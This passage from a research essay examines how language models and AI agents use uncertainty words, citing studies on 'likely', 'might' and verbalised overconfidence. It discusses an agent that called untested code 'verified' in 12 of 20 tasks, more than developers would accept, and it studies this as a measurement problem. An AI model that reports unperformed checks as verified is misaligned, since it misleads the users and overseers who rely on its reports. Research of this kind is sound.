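Kaur also shows that the number of trials can matter less than how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. A and B predict the same result when the test passed and the code was plainly right, so a thousand such tasks would not help the researcher choose between them, whereas one untested task changes the odds by a factor of 8 or 4.5.

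### Developers' judgments and new domains

Developers may not all use "verified" in sense A either. The researcher can show them the same logs, with the agent's word blanked out, and ask whether they would write "verified" there. Suppose 20 developers judge the 20 untested tasks. The typical developer accepts the word in three of them, and the most any developer accepts is nine. The agent used it in 12, which is outside the developers' range. If some developers had accepted it in 12 or more, the agent would be using the word as some people do, and the remaining problem would be that its readers disagree about when the word applies.

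The developers need to know as much about each task as the agent did. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same probability word to mean a higher chance when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Developers might similarly accept "verified" for a spelling correction that somebody has reread but require a test for code that handles payments.

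The researcher should then try other tasks, such as checking a quotation or a hotel's address. She has to decide in advance what counts as a test for each task, such as opening the original text to check a quotation. If the agent writes "verified" whenever it is confident, even without a test, reading B extends beyond code. If it does this only with code, the habit may come from the reports it saw in training.

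### Intervening on a feature

Suppose a feature is active just before the agent writes "verified" about untested code. The feature might stand for confidence or only make that word more likely. The researcher can suppress it and compare the effect with suppressing random features. If it stands for confidence, suppressing it should also change the agent's other behavior, such as whether it rereads the file or adds a warning. Besides random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing against partly trained copies. If the researcher finds an equally convincing "confidence" feature in a copy that can't yet write reports, the label is doubtful.

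*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reports a similar test of "might" and "could" in Qwen3-4B. The stories came from *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen). In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If we know it isn't in the red or the white box, it *is* in the blue one, but if we know only that it isn't in the white box, it *might* be in the blue one.

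The features came from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but approximates one step of the model's computation. The researchers chose 20 features that were more active on the uncertain stories and made the model more likely to output "might" or "could". Amplifying them to 2.5 times their normal strength corrected 32 of 34 answers that had been too certain. Suppressing them on stories the model had got right reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, while random features had no such effect.

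As in Liu and Deng's experiment, the way the researchers had chosen the features made this result likely. In a better test, amplifying the features also changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know". But when the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, only one of 241 overconfident ratings changed. The features may not affect numerical ratings, or the probability of answering 5, which averaged 95% in these cases, may have been too high for them to change the answer.

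### What "likely" means to people and models

Psychologists have been asking people for decades what numbers probability words stand for, so models' answers can be compared with people's. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each. They asked each question ten times and compared the averages with combined results from 20 studies of people.

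Overall, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. But some people put "possible" near 0 and others near 50, so few answer near the average of 37, and a model that answers 51 is close to the second group.

The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more like exact opposites than people did. If the words were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. A model that treated the words as exact opposites would be more logical than human speakers, but it would match their usage less well.

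In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word, and later asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, worse than the 25 it would have scored by answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers more consistent but no closer to people's. One small model sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt instead of doing the task.

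Older models gave "likely" a stronger meaning. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models' answers on 17 expressions with those of 123 people. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon) reports that people took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often gave it about four-fifths.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They showed nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, framed as predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. For each list, the models chose from seven phrases for how likely the event was and seven for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases differed from expert values by an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its certainty phrases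 scored just 0.37 out of 1, although it gave the same answer every time. Getting the same answer repeatedly therefore doesn't show that a model's word is right.

That low score may be partly due to the test's design, which penalised models for leaving some of the seven phrases unused. Even in the most spread-out lists, most estimates were within about 14 percentage points of the average, so a person might reasonably have called all the predictions fairly certain.

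These studies asked models about words or had them choose from a list. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use the words when answering questions. They gave each expression the score that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Expression | Score for GPT-4o | Probability according to people |
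|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

So "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", although people rank them in the opposite order. The exact scores are less reliable than their order. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and three different expressions share the score 0.355, which suggests that the scores were rescaled and perhaps that some expressions had too few examples. The score of 0 for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer containing it was wrong.

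Even a reliable score of this kind wouldn't establish what the word means. A forecaster who says "very likely" and is right a third of the time may understand the words but be overconfident. To tell whether a speaker is overconfident or uses the words differently, a researcher has to measure how confident the speaker was.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

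confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given expression. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the value for "probably" would be 0.7.

For GPT-5, the values from one set of questions predicted its confidence in new sentences from the same set with an average error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other sets. Readers could therefore infer less about its confidence from "probably" when the subject changed, which is why the test of "verified" needs new domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but its expressions all went with rather similar levels of confidence, which makes small errors easier to get.

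Most models ranked the expressions fairly consistently across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The study shows that the models are inconsistent. People's use of these words also varies with the subject, but the study has no matching figures for people, so it doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than they are.

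### Field practices applied to models

Matthewson agrees with the linguist Kate Davidson that research can be more or less experimental in several separate ways, such as how closely it controls the context, the wording and the type of answer. Researchers can control all three more closely with a model than with a consultant, but most field practices need some changes before they can be used with a model. The table leaves out interventions on features, which have no counterpart in fieldwork.

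| Field practice | What it can verify in a model | What researchers must alter | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting texts | That the model uses a word in an unexpected way | Search all available checkpoints and have people label a sample | Which uses the model would reject |
| Asking for a definition | That the definition predicts or reproduces the word's use | Test it on cases the model hasn't seen | That the model consulted its own usage to produce it |
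| Judgments in described situations | That the model accepts and rejects sentences where people do | Use separate queries and include situations that don't fit | That it uses the word the same way in its own work |
| Matching tasks | That a sentence can have a particular reading | Include readings that the model should refuse | How often the model intends that reading |
| Minimal pairs | That one particular difference changes the response | Build the difference into the agent's files, tools or logs | That no other difference matters |
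| Stimulus sets | Which items in a domain the word covers | Remove clues such as object names and compare the results with the spread among speakers | How the word applies outside the set |
| Working with several consultants | That a usage is shared | Test different models, since repeated runs of one model count as one speaker | That people share it too |
| Comparing stages of a language | That a word's use changed during training | Sort the uses without knowing which checkpoint they came from | Whether the model's answers depend on the new use |
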